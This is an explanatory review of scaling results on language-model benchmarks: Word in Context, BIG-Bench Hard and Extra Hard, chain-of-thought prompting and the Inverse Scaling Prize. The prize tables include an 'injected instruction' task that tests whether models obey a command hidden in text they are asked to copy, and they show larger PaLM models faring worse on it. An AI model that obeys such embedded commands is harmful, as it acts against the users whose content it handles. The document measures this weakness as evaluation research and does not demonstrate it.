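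Besides the differences in data and design that Wei and colleagues suspect, the models they list differ in how much text they were trained on. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM was trained on 780 billion tokens, compared with 300 billion for GPT-3 and 674 billion for the largest LaMDA. Since Chinchilla outperformed the larger Gopher after training on more text, part of PaLM's advantage over GPT-3 could also come from its additional training text. This is a less likely explanation for its advantage over LaMDA, which was trained on almost as much.

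### Smaller models that beat chance

Newer models beat chance on tests like WiC at a fraction of PaLM's size. In *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, all trained to follow instructions. They built new questions because the original ones have been public for years and may be in the models' training text. The table gives accuracy on 1,185 new pairs from WordNet when the models answered directly and when the prompt also listed the word's possible senses.

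| Model | Direct answer | Senses listed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 59.1% | 64.1% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 75.1% | 80.4% |
| DeepSeek's version of Llama, 8 billion | 69.9% | 76.4% |
| DeepSeek's version of Llama, 70 billion | 73.5% | 77.6% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 59.7% | 63.5% |
| Mixtral, 8 × 7 billion | 68.6% | 69.5% |

All six models read from left to right, and the lowest score is six standard errors above chance, so the task needs neither a bidirectional design nor hundreds of billions of parameters. The larger model in each pair did better, but the two 8-billion-parameter models are almost 11 points apart on direct answers, three times the gap between DeepSeek's small and large versions.

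Accuracy also depends on how the question is asked. On an easier test built from 20 words with clearly distinct senses, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 61.5% when it had the list of senses and explained its answer. Zhou and colleagues then had it choose a sense for each sentence separately and compared the two choices automatically, which raised its score to 82.3%. The model could often identify the senses but did much worse when it had to compare them itself.

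The models also leaned towards answering that the meanings were different. On the easier test, with no list and no explanation, they were right on 94% of the pairs with different meanings but only 56% of the pairs with the same meaning. Zhou and colleagues think the models often draw finer distinctions than the dictionary labels do. When annotators reviewed 140 of the models' errors on the WordNet pairs, they judged the model to be right in 76. The highest achievable score on that test may therefore be well below 100%, much as people scored only 57% on the closely related senses that the original WiC left out.

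Unclear sense boundaries are a poor explanation for GPT-3's score, though. People without a dictionary got 80% on the same test, and GPT-3 had 32 solved examples to show it where the boundaries were. GPT-3 may have preferred one label or had trouble with the comparison step, and a researcher could check for either by looking at the probabilities behind its answers. Without that check, the result shows only that GPT-3 couldn't do WiC with these prompts at up to 175 billion parameters. PaLM's checkpoints suggest that GPT-3 was below a threshold, but they can't show where the threshold was for GPT-3's training recipe, because OpenAI trained no larger model in that family.

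## Flat BIG-bench tasks and chain-of-thought prompting

Word in Context had plenty of company in 2022. Wei and colleagues listed 45 BIG-bench tasks on which no model they examined beat chance, not even the 540-billion-parameter PaLM. Most of the tasks fall into five rough groups:

- pictures turned into text, such as handwritten digits and small photographs encoded as strings of characters
- code, such as writing short programs or translating an English question into a database query
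- games and conversations with many turns, such as twenty questions
- fine judgements about language, such as whether the same person wrote two passages
- problems that take several steps in order, such as solving a sudoku, finding a checkmate or following a series of swaps

These groups probably don't share one explanation. The picture tasks may call for different training, while a model that has to follow a series of swaps may only need somewhere to keep track of them. The standard BIG-bench prompts didn't provide that space, so chain-of-thought prompting is a natural thing to try on the step-by-step tasks.

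### How BIG-Bench Hard was chosen

In 2022, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues ran this test on a subset of BIG-bench that they called BIG-Bench Hard. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, describe how Suzgun's team chose the tasks. The team dropped a task if any of these was true:

- it had more than three subtasks
- it had fewer than 103 examples, so that fewer than 100 would remain after three went into the prompt
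- nobody had measured how well people did on it
- its scoring rule was something other than multiple-choice accuracy or exact match
- the best reported model already beat the average human rater

This left 23 tasks. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the team randomly sampled up to 250 questions from each subtask, for a total of 6,511. Six of the 23 tasks are on the list of flat tasks.

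| Task | What the model has to do | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Formal fallacies | Decide whether an argument is logically valid | 50% |
| Multistep arithmetic | Evaluate an expression with several brackets | about 0% |
| Navigate | Say whether a list of moves ends where it started | 50% |
| Salient translation error detection | Name the type of error in a translated sentence | 17% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | Say who holds what after a series of swaps | 14–33% |
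| Web of lies | Say whether the last person in a chain of claims tells the truth | 50% |

"Hard" in BIG-Bench Hard meant only that the best model did worse than the average person. On most of its tasks, scores did not stay flat as models grew. Nine of the tasks are on Wei's lists of emergent abilities, and scores on four others had risen smoothly with model size.

The other 39 flat tasks are not in BIG-Bench Hard. A model at chance rarely beats the average person, so most of these tasks must have been excluded for reasons other than strong model performance, such as having too few examples or no human scores. Results on BIG-Bench Hard therefore don't show whether these 39 tasks were real scaling failures.

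### A web-of-lies question

Here is a made-up question in the style of the web-of-lies task. Ana tells the truth. Ben says Ana lies. Carla says Ben lies. Dev says Carla tells the truth. Ema says Dev lies. Farid says Ema lies. Does Farid tell the truth?

With an ordinary prompt, the model's whole answer is "yes" or "no". In a chain-of-thought prompt, the solved examples include their working, and the model writes something like this before it answers:

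1. Ana tells the truth and Ben says she lies, so Ben lies.
2. Carla says Ben lies, which is correct, so Carla tells the truth.
3. Dev says Carla tells the truth, which is correct, so Dev tells the truth.
4. Ema says Dev lies, which is wrong, so Ema lies.
5. Farid says Ema lies, which is correct, so Farid tells the truth.

The answer is yes. Suppose that a model gets each of the five steps wrong with probability $e$, independently. A single error reverses every later conclusion, and a second error reverses them back, so the final answer is right whenever the number of errors is even. Each step therefore multiplies the difference between the probability of being right and the probability of being wrong by $(1-e)-e = 1-2e$. After $L$ steps, the probability of a correct answer is

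$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + (1-2e)^{L}\right).$$

With $e = 0.2$ and $L = 5$, this gives $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0.6^5)$, or 54%. The model makes no errors 33% of the time, and its errors cancel out another 21% of the time. With $e = 0.02$, it gives 91%.

The last column of the table shows how many questions a test needs before the expected score is two standard errors above chance.

| Error rate per step | Correct final answers | Questions needed |
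|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50.5% | about 38,000 |
| 20% | 54% | about 660 |
| 10% | 66% | 37 |
| 5% | 80% | 12 |
| 2% | 91% | 6 |

A guesser's score on 250 questions has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points, so 54% is only 1.2 standard errors above chance. If the error rate in judging single claims fell from 30% to 20% across a family of models, their curve on BIG-Bench Hard would still look flat.

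Edit distance gave credit for each correct digit in the long sums, but the answer to a web-of-lies question is a single word, so there is nothing to give partial credit for. A continuous score wouldn't help much either. If a model's internal steps are wrong 20% of the time, it can't do better than assign a probability of about 0.54 to the right answer, and its Brier score would be almost the same as if it had guessed. The model really has lost nearly all the information by the time it answers. A researcher can see its skill at single steps only by asking about them separately or by having the model write them down.

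### What written steps add

A model must compute a direct answer in a single pass through its layers. If it writes "Ben lies" first, those words become input to the next pass, which can start from that result instead of working it out again. A model with $D$ layers that writes $T$ tokens of working can therefore perform up to about $T \times D$ sequential operations, compared with $D$ for a direct answer.

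Guhao Feng and colleagues proved the main theoretical result on chain of thought in 2023. They studied how transformers, the network design behind all the models in this section, evaluate bracketed arithmetic expressions modulo a prime number, which keeps the values small. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer such problems directly at every length unless its width grows faster than any polynomial in the length. But a small transformer of fixed size can solve them all if it writes out the intermediate steps.

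The theorem is about expressions of unlimited length, so it doesn't explain why large models failed on five-step questions. A model also doesn't need one layer per step. It can combine eight swaps in pairs, then combine the four results in pairs, and then the last two, which takes three rounds instead of eight. On web of lies it can skip the chain, because the last person tells the truth exactly when the number of claims that someone lies is even. The largest GPT-3 model has 96 layers, which is plenty for either method. It seems more likely that training hadn't taught the models these shortcuts than that they had too few layers to use them.

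The evidence on how chain-of-thought prompting works in practice comes mainly from Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They tried three variations on maths word problems, using the largest LaMDA and PaLM models:

- In one, the model wrote only an equation before its answer. This helped on problems with one or two steps but not much on GSM8K, a set of harder school problems.
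- In another, it wrote a row of dots as long as the equation would have been. Its accuracy was about the same as with no working, so extra passes alone weren't enough.
- In the third, it gave the answer first and the reasoning afterwards. This was no better than no working either, so the gain didn't come from the prompt reminding the model of relevant facts.

The dots are weaker evidence than they look, since nobody had trained these models to compute anything while writing dots. But together the results suggest that the extra passes help because each one produces a result that later passes can use.

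Wei and colleagues also read the working behind 100 of LaMDA's answers to GSM8K problems. Of the 50 correct answers, 48 had correct working, and the other two reached the right answer by coincidence. Of the 50 wrong answers, 46% had working that was correct except for a minor mistake, such as a calculation error, and 54% had major errors.

### Examples with bad logic

In *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, however, Schaeffer and colleagues rewrote the chain-of-thought examples in the BIG-Bench Hard prompts so that the reasoning made no sense but the final answers were still correct. In one example, the reasoning was that English doesn't allow multiple negatives, so "not not True" means "not True". They tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained on large amounts of code. On average across the 23 tasks, the nonsensical examples worked almost as well as the sensible ones, and both beat prompts that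 asked for the answer directly.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found mistakes in the original prompts for three tasks, all on the flat list. In the multistep arithmetic prompt, the working changes −41 to −61 for no reason and still arrives at 123, the right answer for −41 × −3. The navigate prompt gets one position wrong. The web-of-lies prompt only misspells a name, though they count this as a logical error.

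They conclude that valid reasoning in the prompt isn't the main cause of the gains. That seems right, but it doesn't extend to the steps the model writes itself. An example with invalid reasoning still shows the model that it should write steps in order and finish with an answer, and a model that can already judge single steps may then do them correctly. The experiment measured only final answers, so it doesn't show how often Codex's own steps were valid. The average over 23 tasks could also hide a bigger difference between valid and invalid examples on tasks that depend on exact steps, because it includes many language tasks on which neither kind helped much.

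So chain-of-thought prompting adds computation, which lets the model use an ability it already had for single steps. A flat curve for direct answers is a fair measure of what the models can do in one pass, but reading it as a limit on the model is misleading. Wei and colleagues likewise call standard prompting only a lower bound on a model's capabilities.

### Which tasks gained

Suzgun and colleagues reported that, with chain-of-thought prompting, PaLM beat the average human rater on 10 of the 23 BIG-Bench Hard tasks and Codex did so on 17. The benchmark includes only tasks on which no model had beaten that average with direct answers.

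Schaeffer and colleagues' replot of Suzgun's data showed that Codex gained more than PaLM or InstructGPT. Most of its gain came from algorithmic tasks, where the model has to apply exact rules in order. Its gains on language tasks were small, and it did worse on some of them. This fits the idea that the written steps add computation. Tracking swaps breaks down into simple steps, and each written step gives a result that the next one needs. Detecting sarcasm doesn't break down like this, so the written steps may do little more than justify a guess.

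Wei and colleagues found a similar split in the chain-of-thought paper. On maths problems that needed a single step, chain-of-thought prompting gave a very small gain or a loss. PaLM 540B also gained little on a test of commonsense questions. But on BIG-bench's sports understanding task, which asks whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible, PaLM 540B reached 95.4% with the prompting, compared with 84% for an unaided sports enthusiast. On this task the model can reason usefully in two short steps, first recalling which sport the athlete plays and then checking whether the action belongs to that sport.

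Scores also varied between models of the same size. Tay and colleagues tested three 540-billion-parameter models on BIG-Bench Hard with chain-of-thought prompting. PaLM averaged 44.8%, and U-PaLM, which had also improved on the navigate task without written steps, averaged 49.6%. Minerva, a version of PaLM with extra training on mathematical text, averaged 37.2%. It had beaten PaLM on GSM8K, but its advantage in written mathematics evidently didn't extend to other kinds of written reasoning.

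Later models beat chance on formal fallacies without writing out any steps. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2025) asked GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large 2 to answer directly on this task and on causal judgement, and the models scored between 62% and 70% on both. On formal fallacies, even 62% is almost four standard errors above chance. GPT-4 Turbo reached 74% on formal fallacies with a more elaborate prompt, in which it chose and adapted a reasoning plan before answering, but that gain is small compared with the one from newer models.

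Pawitan and Holmes also asked the models to think again carefully after their first answers. GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral became less accurate, because they changed too many answers that had been right. When Mistral changed an answer, the new one was right only about a third of the time. Asking a model for a second direct answer isn't a substitute for having it write out its steps.

### Gains that appeared only in large models

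In 2022, Wei and colleagues tested chain-of-thought prompting on GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM models of several sizes, as well as on Codex and another Google model. The method had a flat curve of its own, helping only at around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning, and many did worse than when they answered directly.

The small models failed even on very simple tasks. In one, a coin starts heads up, several people either flip it or leave it alone, and the model must say whether it is still heads up. This has the same structure as web of lies, since a flip reverses the answer just as a claim that someone lies does. The examples in the prompt showed how to solve the problem, so the model only had to repeat the procedure with new names.

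PaLM 540B solved nearly all the coin problems with chain-of-thought prompting. It could also solve them without it when they were no longer than the examples in the prompt, which the largest LaMDA model couldn't do. On longer problems, even PaLM 540B failed when it answered directly, while accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting rose with model size. So PaLM 540B seems to have learned to do a short chain of steps in one pass but not a longer one.

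The true/false formula suggests one reason why the gains appeared so abruptly. Even if the error rate per written step falls smoothly with model size, a fall from 20% to 2% raises accuracy on a five-step chain from 54% to 91%. Wei and colleagues object to this kind of argument in their paper on emergent abilities, pointing out that compounding errors don't explain why the quality of the intermediate steps suddenly rises above chance.

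Settling this would require scoring the reasoning steps in a model family with many sizes. In the chain-of-thought paper, Wei and colleagues examined the errors in PaLM 62B's reasoning and found that PaLM 540B fixed many of those caused by a missing step or a misunderstood question. The steps therefore improved with scale, but we can't tell from two sizes whether they improved gradually.

The 100-billion-parameter threshold was also specific to those models. The table in Wei's emergence paper shows gains starting at 68 billion parameters for LaMDA on word problems and 62 billion for PaLM on questions that need several facts. Results from 2025 show much smaller models doing well with written steps after the right training.

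### BIG-Bench Extra Hard

*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best models averaged above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard by early 2025. The six flat tasks therefore can't all have stayed flat, because a model that guessed on all six and got everything else right would average only about 80%.

Kazemi and colleagues also point out several weaknesses in BIG-Bench Hard that make a high average less impressive. Eight of the 23 tasks have only two possible answers, so guessing earns a lot of points. The questions are short, about 700 characters on average, and usually need only a few steps. Some also have shortcuts. For example, the geometric shapes task asks which shape a set of drawing commands produces, and the answer is "triangle" whenever there are exactly three line commands.

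BIG-Bench Extra Hard replaces each of the original 23 tasks with a harder one. The table shows three models' accuracy on the replacements for the six tasks that were flat in 2022. GPT-4o is a general-purpose model, while DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini are reasoning models, trained to work through problems at length in writing before they answer.

| Flat task in 2022 | Harder replacement | Guessing | GPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 | o3-mini |
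|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal fallacies | Logic-grid puzzles with distracting clues | 15.4% | 32.0% | 8.0% | 67.5% |
| Multistep arithmetic | Arithmetic with newly invented operations | 0.0% | 5.5% | 46.5% | 73.0% |
| Navigate | Moves on maps with objects at each point | 5.2% | 14.0% | 37.0% | 48.5% |
| Salient translation errors | Puzzles about an unfamiliar language | 0.0% | 15.5% | 19.5% | 17.0% |
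| Tracking shuffled objects | Much longer series of swaps | 14.3% | 14.0% | 6.0% | 49.5% |
| Web of lies | Longer chains, some with unknown answers | 5.5% | 14.5% | 29.5% | 43.0% |

The pattern resembles Codex's on BIG-Bench Hard. o3-mini scored far higher than GPT-4o on tasks with exact steps and about the same on the language puzzles. On other tasks in the benchmark, o3-mini scored 90.0% at counting objects in a long list, compared with 6.5% for GPT-4o, but it was worse at detecting sarcasm (24.0% against 38.5%) and at choosing the funniest caption for a cartoon (16.0% against 23.0%). Both models scored 54.0% on questions about causes.

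DeepSeek R1 scored below chance on the logic-grid puzzles and the shuffled-objects task. Kazemi and colleagues looked into scores like these and found that, in most cases, the models hadn't finished within the output length they could manage. Their text had started to degenerate, and they gave no final answer to mark. These scores therefore partly measure how long a model can keep writing coherently, and they may underestimate how well R1 could follow the steps.

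#### New flat curves

BIG-Bench Extra Hard also produced flat curves. Kazemi and colleagues tested three sizes of Gemma 3, a family of open-weight Google models.

| Task | 4 billion | 12 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multistep arithmetic | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Object counting | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Temporal sequences | 1.0% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Shuffled objects | 1.0% | 7.0% | 5.0% |

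Each of these tasks has 200 questions, so one correct answer raises accuracy by 0.5 percentage points, and a score of zero means only that true accuracy is probably below 1.5%.

A model about the same size as the largest Gemma did much better on one of these tasks, multistep arithmetic. DeepSeek took Qwen 32B, an open model from Alibaba, and trained it further on reasoning written by R1. It scored 36.0%, more than six times GPT-4o's score. The comparison with Gemma isn't clean because the two started from different base models, but the 7-billion-parameter Qwen that Kazemi and colleagues tested scored 0.0%, so the Qwen family had no obvious head start. Training a model to write good reasoning seems to have produced the kind of gain here that a much larger model produced in 2022. It didn't help everywhere. Across all 23 tasks, the DeepSeek version of Qwen averaged 19.2%, a little below GPT-4o's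 22.3%.

#### How the benchmark keeps scores low

One reason to be careful with the overall scores is the way Kazemi and colleagues built the benchmark. They made each task harder until two Google models, one general-purpose and one trained to reason, both scored below 70%. Low scores were therefore partly a condition for including a task, as with TruthfulQA's filtered questions, and Kazemi and colleagues warn that comparing those two models with others may not be fair. When they first lengthened the true/false expressions in one task, accuracy stayed high because the model had written the expression as a line of Python. They then replaced some of the "true" and "false" terms with sentences the code couldn't evaluate, such as a claim about the capital of Canada.

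The other reason is the scoring rule. The headline figure is an adjusted harmonic mean of a model's accuracies $a_i$, in percent, on the 23 tasks:

$$H = \frac{23}{\sum_{i=1}^{23} \frac{1}{a_i + 1}}.$$

In the harmonic mean, a task on which the model scores zero adds 1 to the sum in the denominator, while a task on which it scores 50% adds only 0.02. DeepSeek R1 scored zero on two tasks, which make up about 59% of its sum. Its harmonic mean is 6.8%, lower than Gemini 2.0 Flash's 9.8%, although its ordinary average is much higher (34.9% against 23.9%). If R1 had scored 50% on those two tasks, its harmonic mean would have been about 16%.

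Kazemi and colleagues chose this rule to reward models that are reliable on every kind of reasoning, but it also makes a flat overall curve likely. A family of models could improve on 20 tasks while its overall score stayed near the bottom because three tasks were still at zero. Plotting the tasks separately shows whether a family is improving.

The best headline scores in that paper were 9.8% for a general-purpose model and 44.8% for a reasoning model, o3-mini. Both are from early 2025, so they are a poor guide to current models. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) still describes even the strongest reasoning models as scoring modestly on the benchmark, but gives no figures.

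### Possible leaks from the test set

Like TruthfulQA, BIG-Bench Hard has been public for years (since 2022), so some of the rise to 90% could come from models that had seen the answers. BIG-bench includes a task called "training on test set" because of this concern. None of the results above measures how large the effect is.

The formal fallacies scores are some evidence against heavy contamination in GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large 2. These models came out about two years after the questions were published, yet each got at least 30% of them wrong when it had to answer directly. A model that had memorised the answer key would do better. Milder effects are still possible, such as a model having learned the format of the questions or the kind of working that solves them. The scores also aren't evidence about newer models.

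As with TruthfulQA, the best test is a set of new questions. For web of lies, navigate, shuffled objects and multistep arithmetic, a short program can generate questions with the same length and wording as the public ones. BIG-Bench Extra Hard doesn't work as this test because its tasks are also longer and more complicated. A model that scores 95% on the original web of lies and 43% on the Extra Hard version may have memorised the original answers, or it may have a small chance of error at each step and more steps to get through. By the formula above, a model with a 2% error rate per step would be right 91% of the time on a five-step chain, 72% on a 20-step chain and 56% on a 50-step chain.

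## The Inverse Scaling Prize: tasks on which larger models scored worse

Most of the curves discussed so far stayed flat until a larger model or a better prompt raised them. On a few tasks, including TruthfulQA, scores fell as models grew. In 2022, researchers ran a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, to find more such tasks. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) describes the contest and its results.

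The organisers offered up to ten third prizes of $5,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and a grand prize of $100,000. They received 99 submissions over two rounds and awarded 11 third prizes, one more than planned, but no second or grand prizes. They judged that no submission made a strong enough case that failing the task would have serious consequences in real use.

Each contestant had to submit at least 300 examples and a scaling curve for GPT-3 models. The organisers then ran the tasks on Gopher, Chinchilla and several unreleased Anthropic model families, which contestants couldn't test themselves. The table lists the winning tasks and the cause McKenzie and colleagues propose for each.

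| Task | What the model has to do | Proposed cause | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | End a famous phrase with a different word | Strong prior | 936 |
| Resisting Correction | Copy a sentence without fixing its mistakes | Strong prior | 7,344 |
| Redefine | Use a symbol's new meaning, such as π = 462 | Strong prior | 1,244 |
| Injected instruction | Copy text without obeying a command inside it | Strong prior | 1,000 |
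| Modus Tollens | Judge a valid "if … then" argument | Unwanted imitation | 1,236 |
| Negated questions (NeQA) | Answer a question that contains "not" | Distractor task | 300 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern | Distractor task | 1,428 |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | Distractor task | 20,897 |
| Into the Unknown | Pick the fact that would help answer a question | Distractor task | 1,824 |
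| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its result | Misleading examples | 315 |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after examples that nearly all share one answer | Misleading examples | 1,000 |

### Why the scoring rule can't explain the falls

Ten of the tasks are multiple-choice, usually with two options, so chance accuracy is usually 50%. The organisers rescaled the probabilities a model gave the options so that they added up to 1. The contest's metric was the cross-entropy loss on the correct option, but the published curves show accuracy.

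If the gap between the correct option and its strongest rival improved on every question as models grew, multiple-choice accuracy could stay flat or rise, but it couldn't fall. When accuracy drops from 50% to 25%, the larger models must be favouring the wrong option on many questions where the smaller ones didn't. A drop that large isn't noise on a test of 300 questions, where a guesser's score has a standard error of 2.9 points.

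Loss alone would be weaker evidence, because a model that is only guessing gets a worse loss when it becomes more confident. Among the winners, this weakness affects only the injected-instruction task, which the organisers scored by the probability the model gave to one correct continuation. The contest also offered two metrics that compare a model's answers to two versions of a prompt, though no winning task used either. McKenzie and colleagues warn that these metrics can create false inverse scaling. If a model improves faster on one version than on the other, the difference between them grows, which can look like growing bias.

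Contestants with access only to public models could have picked questions that GPT-3 happened to get wrong, much as Lin and colleagues did on purpose with TruthfulQA's filtered questions. To guard against this, the organisers gave prizes only to tasks that also showed inverse scaling on some models from the held-out families. They also paid people to answer at least 50 questions from each task, and these answers matched the contestants' labels 98–100% of the time. Without that check, a contestant could have made larger models look worse by swapping the true and false labels on an ordinary quiz.

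The contest can't show how common inverse scaling is, because contestants were looking for it and the organisers rejected most of what they found.

### Four proposed causes

A strong prior is a memorised pattern that overrides the prompt. In one Memo Trap question, the model has to write a quote that starts "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy", choosing between "heavy" and "fonder". In most model families, accuracy on the task fell steadily with size. It rose slightly at the largest sizes in PaLM and Meta's OPT, but both families started above chance and ended below it. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model that chooses "fonder" could still end the quote with "heavy" a few words later. They suggest adding a full stop to each option, although the example they print already has one.

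Unwanted imitation means copying people's mistakes from the training text. One argument in the Modus Tollens task is that if John has a pet, he has a dog; John doesn't have a dog; so he doesn't have a pet. The argument is valid, but people often reject arguments of this form. In every model family that the organisers tested for the contest, smaller models scored close to 100% and larger ones close to 0%.

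This is weak evidence, because the correct answer to all 1,236 questions is "Yes". A model that always says "Yes" scores 100% and one that always says "No" scores 0%, whatever they know about logic. A continuous score wouldn't solve this, since the gap between "Yes" and "No" would still measure a preference for one word. A better test would include invalid arguments, such as "If John has a dog, he has a pet. John doesn't have a dog. Therefore, he doesn't have a pet." Accuracy on the original task also flipped several times during the training of Anthropic's models, which a small change in preference for one word would explain.

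On a distractor task, the model answers an easier question instead of the one in the prompt. NeQA adds "not" after the word "is" in existing multiple-choice questions, which reverses the correct answer. For example, one question asks what a beagle is not a type of, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. Small models scored at about chance, while Gopher, GPT-3 and Anthropic models trained with more than about $10^{22}$ FLOPs scored below chance. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that these larger models could handle the question format but missed the negation.

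Misleading examples are solved examples in the prompt that are correct but fit two rules. Hindsight Neglect gives the model ten bets and asks whether taking each one was the right decision. In all ten, people win the good bets and lose the bad ones. In the final question, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and he wins. The expected value of the bet is

$$0.94 \times (-50) + 0.06 \times 5 = -46.7,$$

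so he made the wrong decision. A model that has learned to look at the result says he made the right one. All the families started near chance on this task and most fell below it at around $10^{22}$ FLOPs.

Two of the other tasks have flaws that make their falling scores harder to interpret. In Pattern Match Suppression, the model has to continue a sequence such as A, B, A, B, A so that it ends "unexpectedly", an instruction that McKenzie and colleagues admit is vague. In Repetitive Algebra, nine of the ten solved examples have the same answer as the final question, so a small model can score well by copying the most common answer. If larger models copy the most recent answer instead, their scores fall, though neither group has solved the equation.

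### A fall followed by a rise

The distractor-task account explains how accuracy can fall as a model improves. Small models can do neither the real task nor the easier distractor task, so they guess. Medium-sized models learn the distractor task first and confidently answer the wrong question. If a still larger model learns the real task, accuracy rises again, which gives U-shaped scaling.

Suppose a model answers a share $d$ of two-option questions as if they were the easy task, answers a share $t$ as intended, and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is

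$$t + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - t - d) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(t - d).$$

In a made-up example, a small model with $t = d = 0$ scores 50%. A medium model with $d = 0.6$ and $t = 0.1$ scores 25%, even though it understands more of the questions. A large model with $d = 0.2$ and $t = 0.7$ scores 75%. Accuracy falls while $d$ grows faster than $t$ and rises when $t$ grows faster.

The formula also shows why the account is hard to test. A score of 25% means that $t - d$ is −0.5, but many combinations of $t$ and $d$ give that difference. If both can be chosen freely, they can fit a fall, a rise or any mixture of the two, so the account doesn't predict the scale at which a curve changes direction.

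For NeQA, a researcher could ask the model the same questions without the "not". A model that ignores the word completely would choose the same option both times, so its two accuracies would add up to 100%. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, suggest an easy task and a real task for each of the eleven prize tasks but call the list speculative. They didn't test the easy tasks separately, and they warn that such a test would be imperfect because the two tasks can help each other as well as compete. For example, to answer the negated question about beagles, a model still has to know that a beagle is a dog.

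The organisers tested Anthropic's models at 15 points during training, from about 34 million to 400 billion tokens. On Pattern Match Suppression, accuracy dropped sharply at around a billion tokens for every size except the smallest, which dropped later. This gives some support to the idea that the models learned to continue patterns before they learned when to stop. On Resisting Correction, though, the largest model's accuracy reversed direction more than once, while the simple version of this idea predicts one fall and one rise.

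### The larger PaLM models

Wei and colleagues ran the prize tasks on four PaLM models, with the same prompts and scoring as the contest. The largest used about four and a half times (they round to five) as much training compute as Chinchilla, which used the most of any model in the contest. The table gives percent accuracy for each model size, except in the last row, which gives the loss (lower is better).

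| Task | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion | Verdict of Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeQA | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | U-shaped |
| Resisting Correction | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | U-shaped |
| Modus Tollens | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | U-shaped |
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | U-shaped |
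| Repetitive Algebra | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | Rising |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | Inverse |
| Into the Unknown | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | Inverse |
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | Inverse |
| Injected instruction (loss) | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | Inverse |

Only four of the eleven tasks still showed inverse scaling, six showed U-shaped scaling, and performance on Repetitive Algebra rose throughout. Wei and colleagues conclude that inverse scaling trends don't necessarily continue in larger models.

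McKenzie and colleagues dispute three of the six U-shaped classifications. On Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA, the largest PaLM still did worse than smaller ones. It also did worse on Modus Tollens, where it scored 76% and the smallest model scored 100%. The curve ended above its starting point only on Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that U-shaped scaling doesn't mean the tasks are solved.

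Whether a curve is labelled inverse or U-shaped also depends on judgement. Wei and colleagues call the curve for the injected-instruction task inverse, although its loss improved from 2.2 to 1.7 between the two largest models. They call Memo Trap U-shaped after a rise from 31.0% to 40.2%. On NeQA, the final rise of 11 points is almost three standard errors, so it is probably real, but the resulting 40% is still below chance.

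Google trained the smallest model in each curve on 40 billion tokens and the other three on 780 billion. On Modus Tollens, Hindsight Neglect and Resisting Correction, the whole fall in score happens between the smallest model and the next one, so longer training, larger size or both could have caused it. On NeQA, Memo Trap and Sig Figs, the rise in score depends entirely on the 540-billion-parameter model.

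The headline result is that PaLM's average accuracy follows a U shape as model size increases, but the size of the first drop depends heavily on the flawed Modus Tollens test. Across the ten tasks scored by accuracy, the average goes from 52.7% to 36.5%, 40.3% and 55.9%. Without Modus Tollens, it goes from 47.5% to 40.5%, 38.4% and 53.6%. The curve is still U-shaped, but the first drop is 7 points instead of 16.

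### One example, and written working

Wei and colleagues then added solved examples to the prompts. In one version, they paired each question with a random example from the same dataset. In a second, they used one fixed example for the whole task. In a third, they used the same fixed example with its working written out, which is chain-of-thought prompting. The table gives the accuracy of the largest PaLM, in percent.

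| Task | Original prompt | Random example | Fixed example | Fixed example with working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeQA | 40.0 | 52.7 | 61.7 | 89.0 |
| Memo Trap | 40.2 | 57.8 | 65.9 | 82.5 |
| Into the Unknown | 36.7 | 47.9 | 47.5 | 83.4 |
| Redefine | 44.1 | 69.1 | 65.3 | 71.4 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 0.1 | 24.4 | 0.2 | 52.2 |
| Sig Figs | 59.9 | 74.2 | 72.8 | 32.5 |
| Repetitive Algebra | 90.6 | 89.6 | 79.3 | 64.5 |

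With a random example, Redefine became flat and the other three inverse tasks became U-shaped. An error in the contest's published data had led an earlier version of the paper to report that Redefine was still inverse. The choice of example also mattered on Pattern Match Suppression, where random examples raised the largest model's score to 24.4%, while the fixed example left it near zero.

Chain-of-thought prompting raised the largest model's score on five of the seven tasks. On NeQA and Into the Unknown, accuracy with this prompting was near chance for the two smallest models and rose to 89.0% and 83.4% for the largest. So the largest PaLM could handle NeQA's negation when it wrote out its reasoning, and its below-chance score came from answering immediately.

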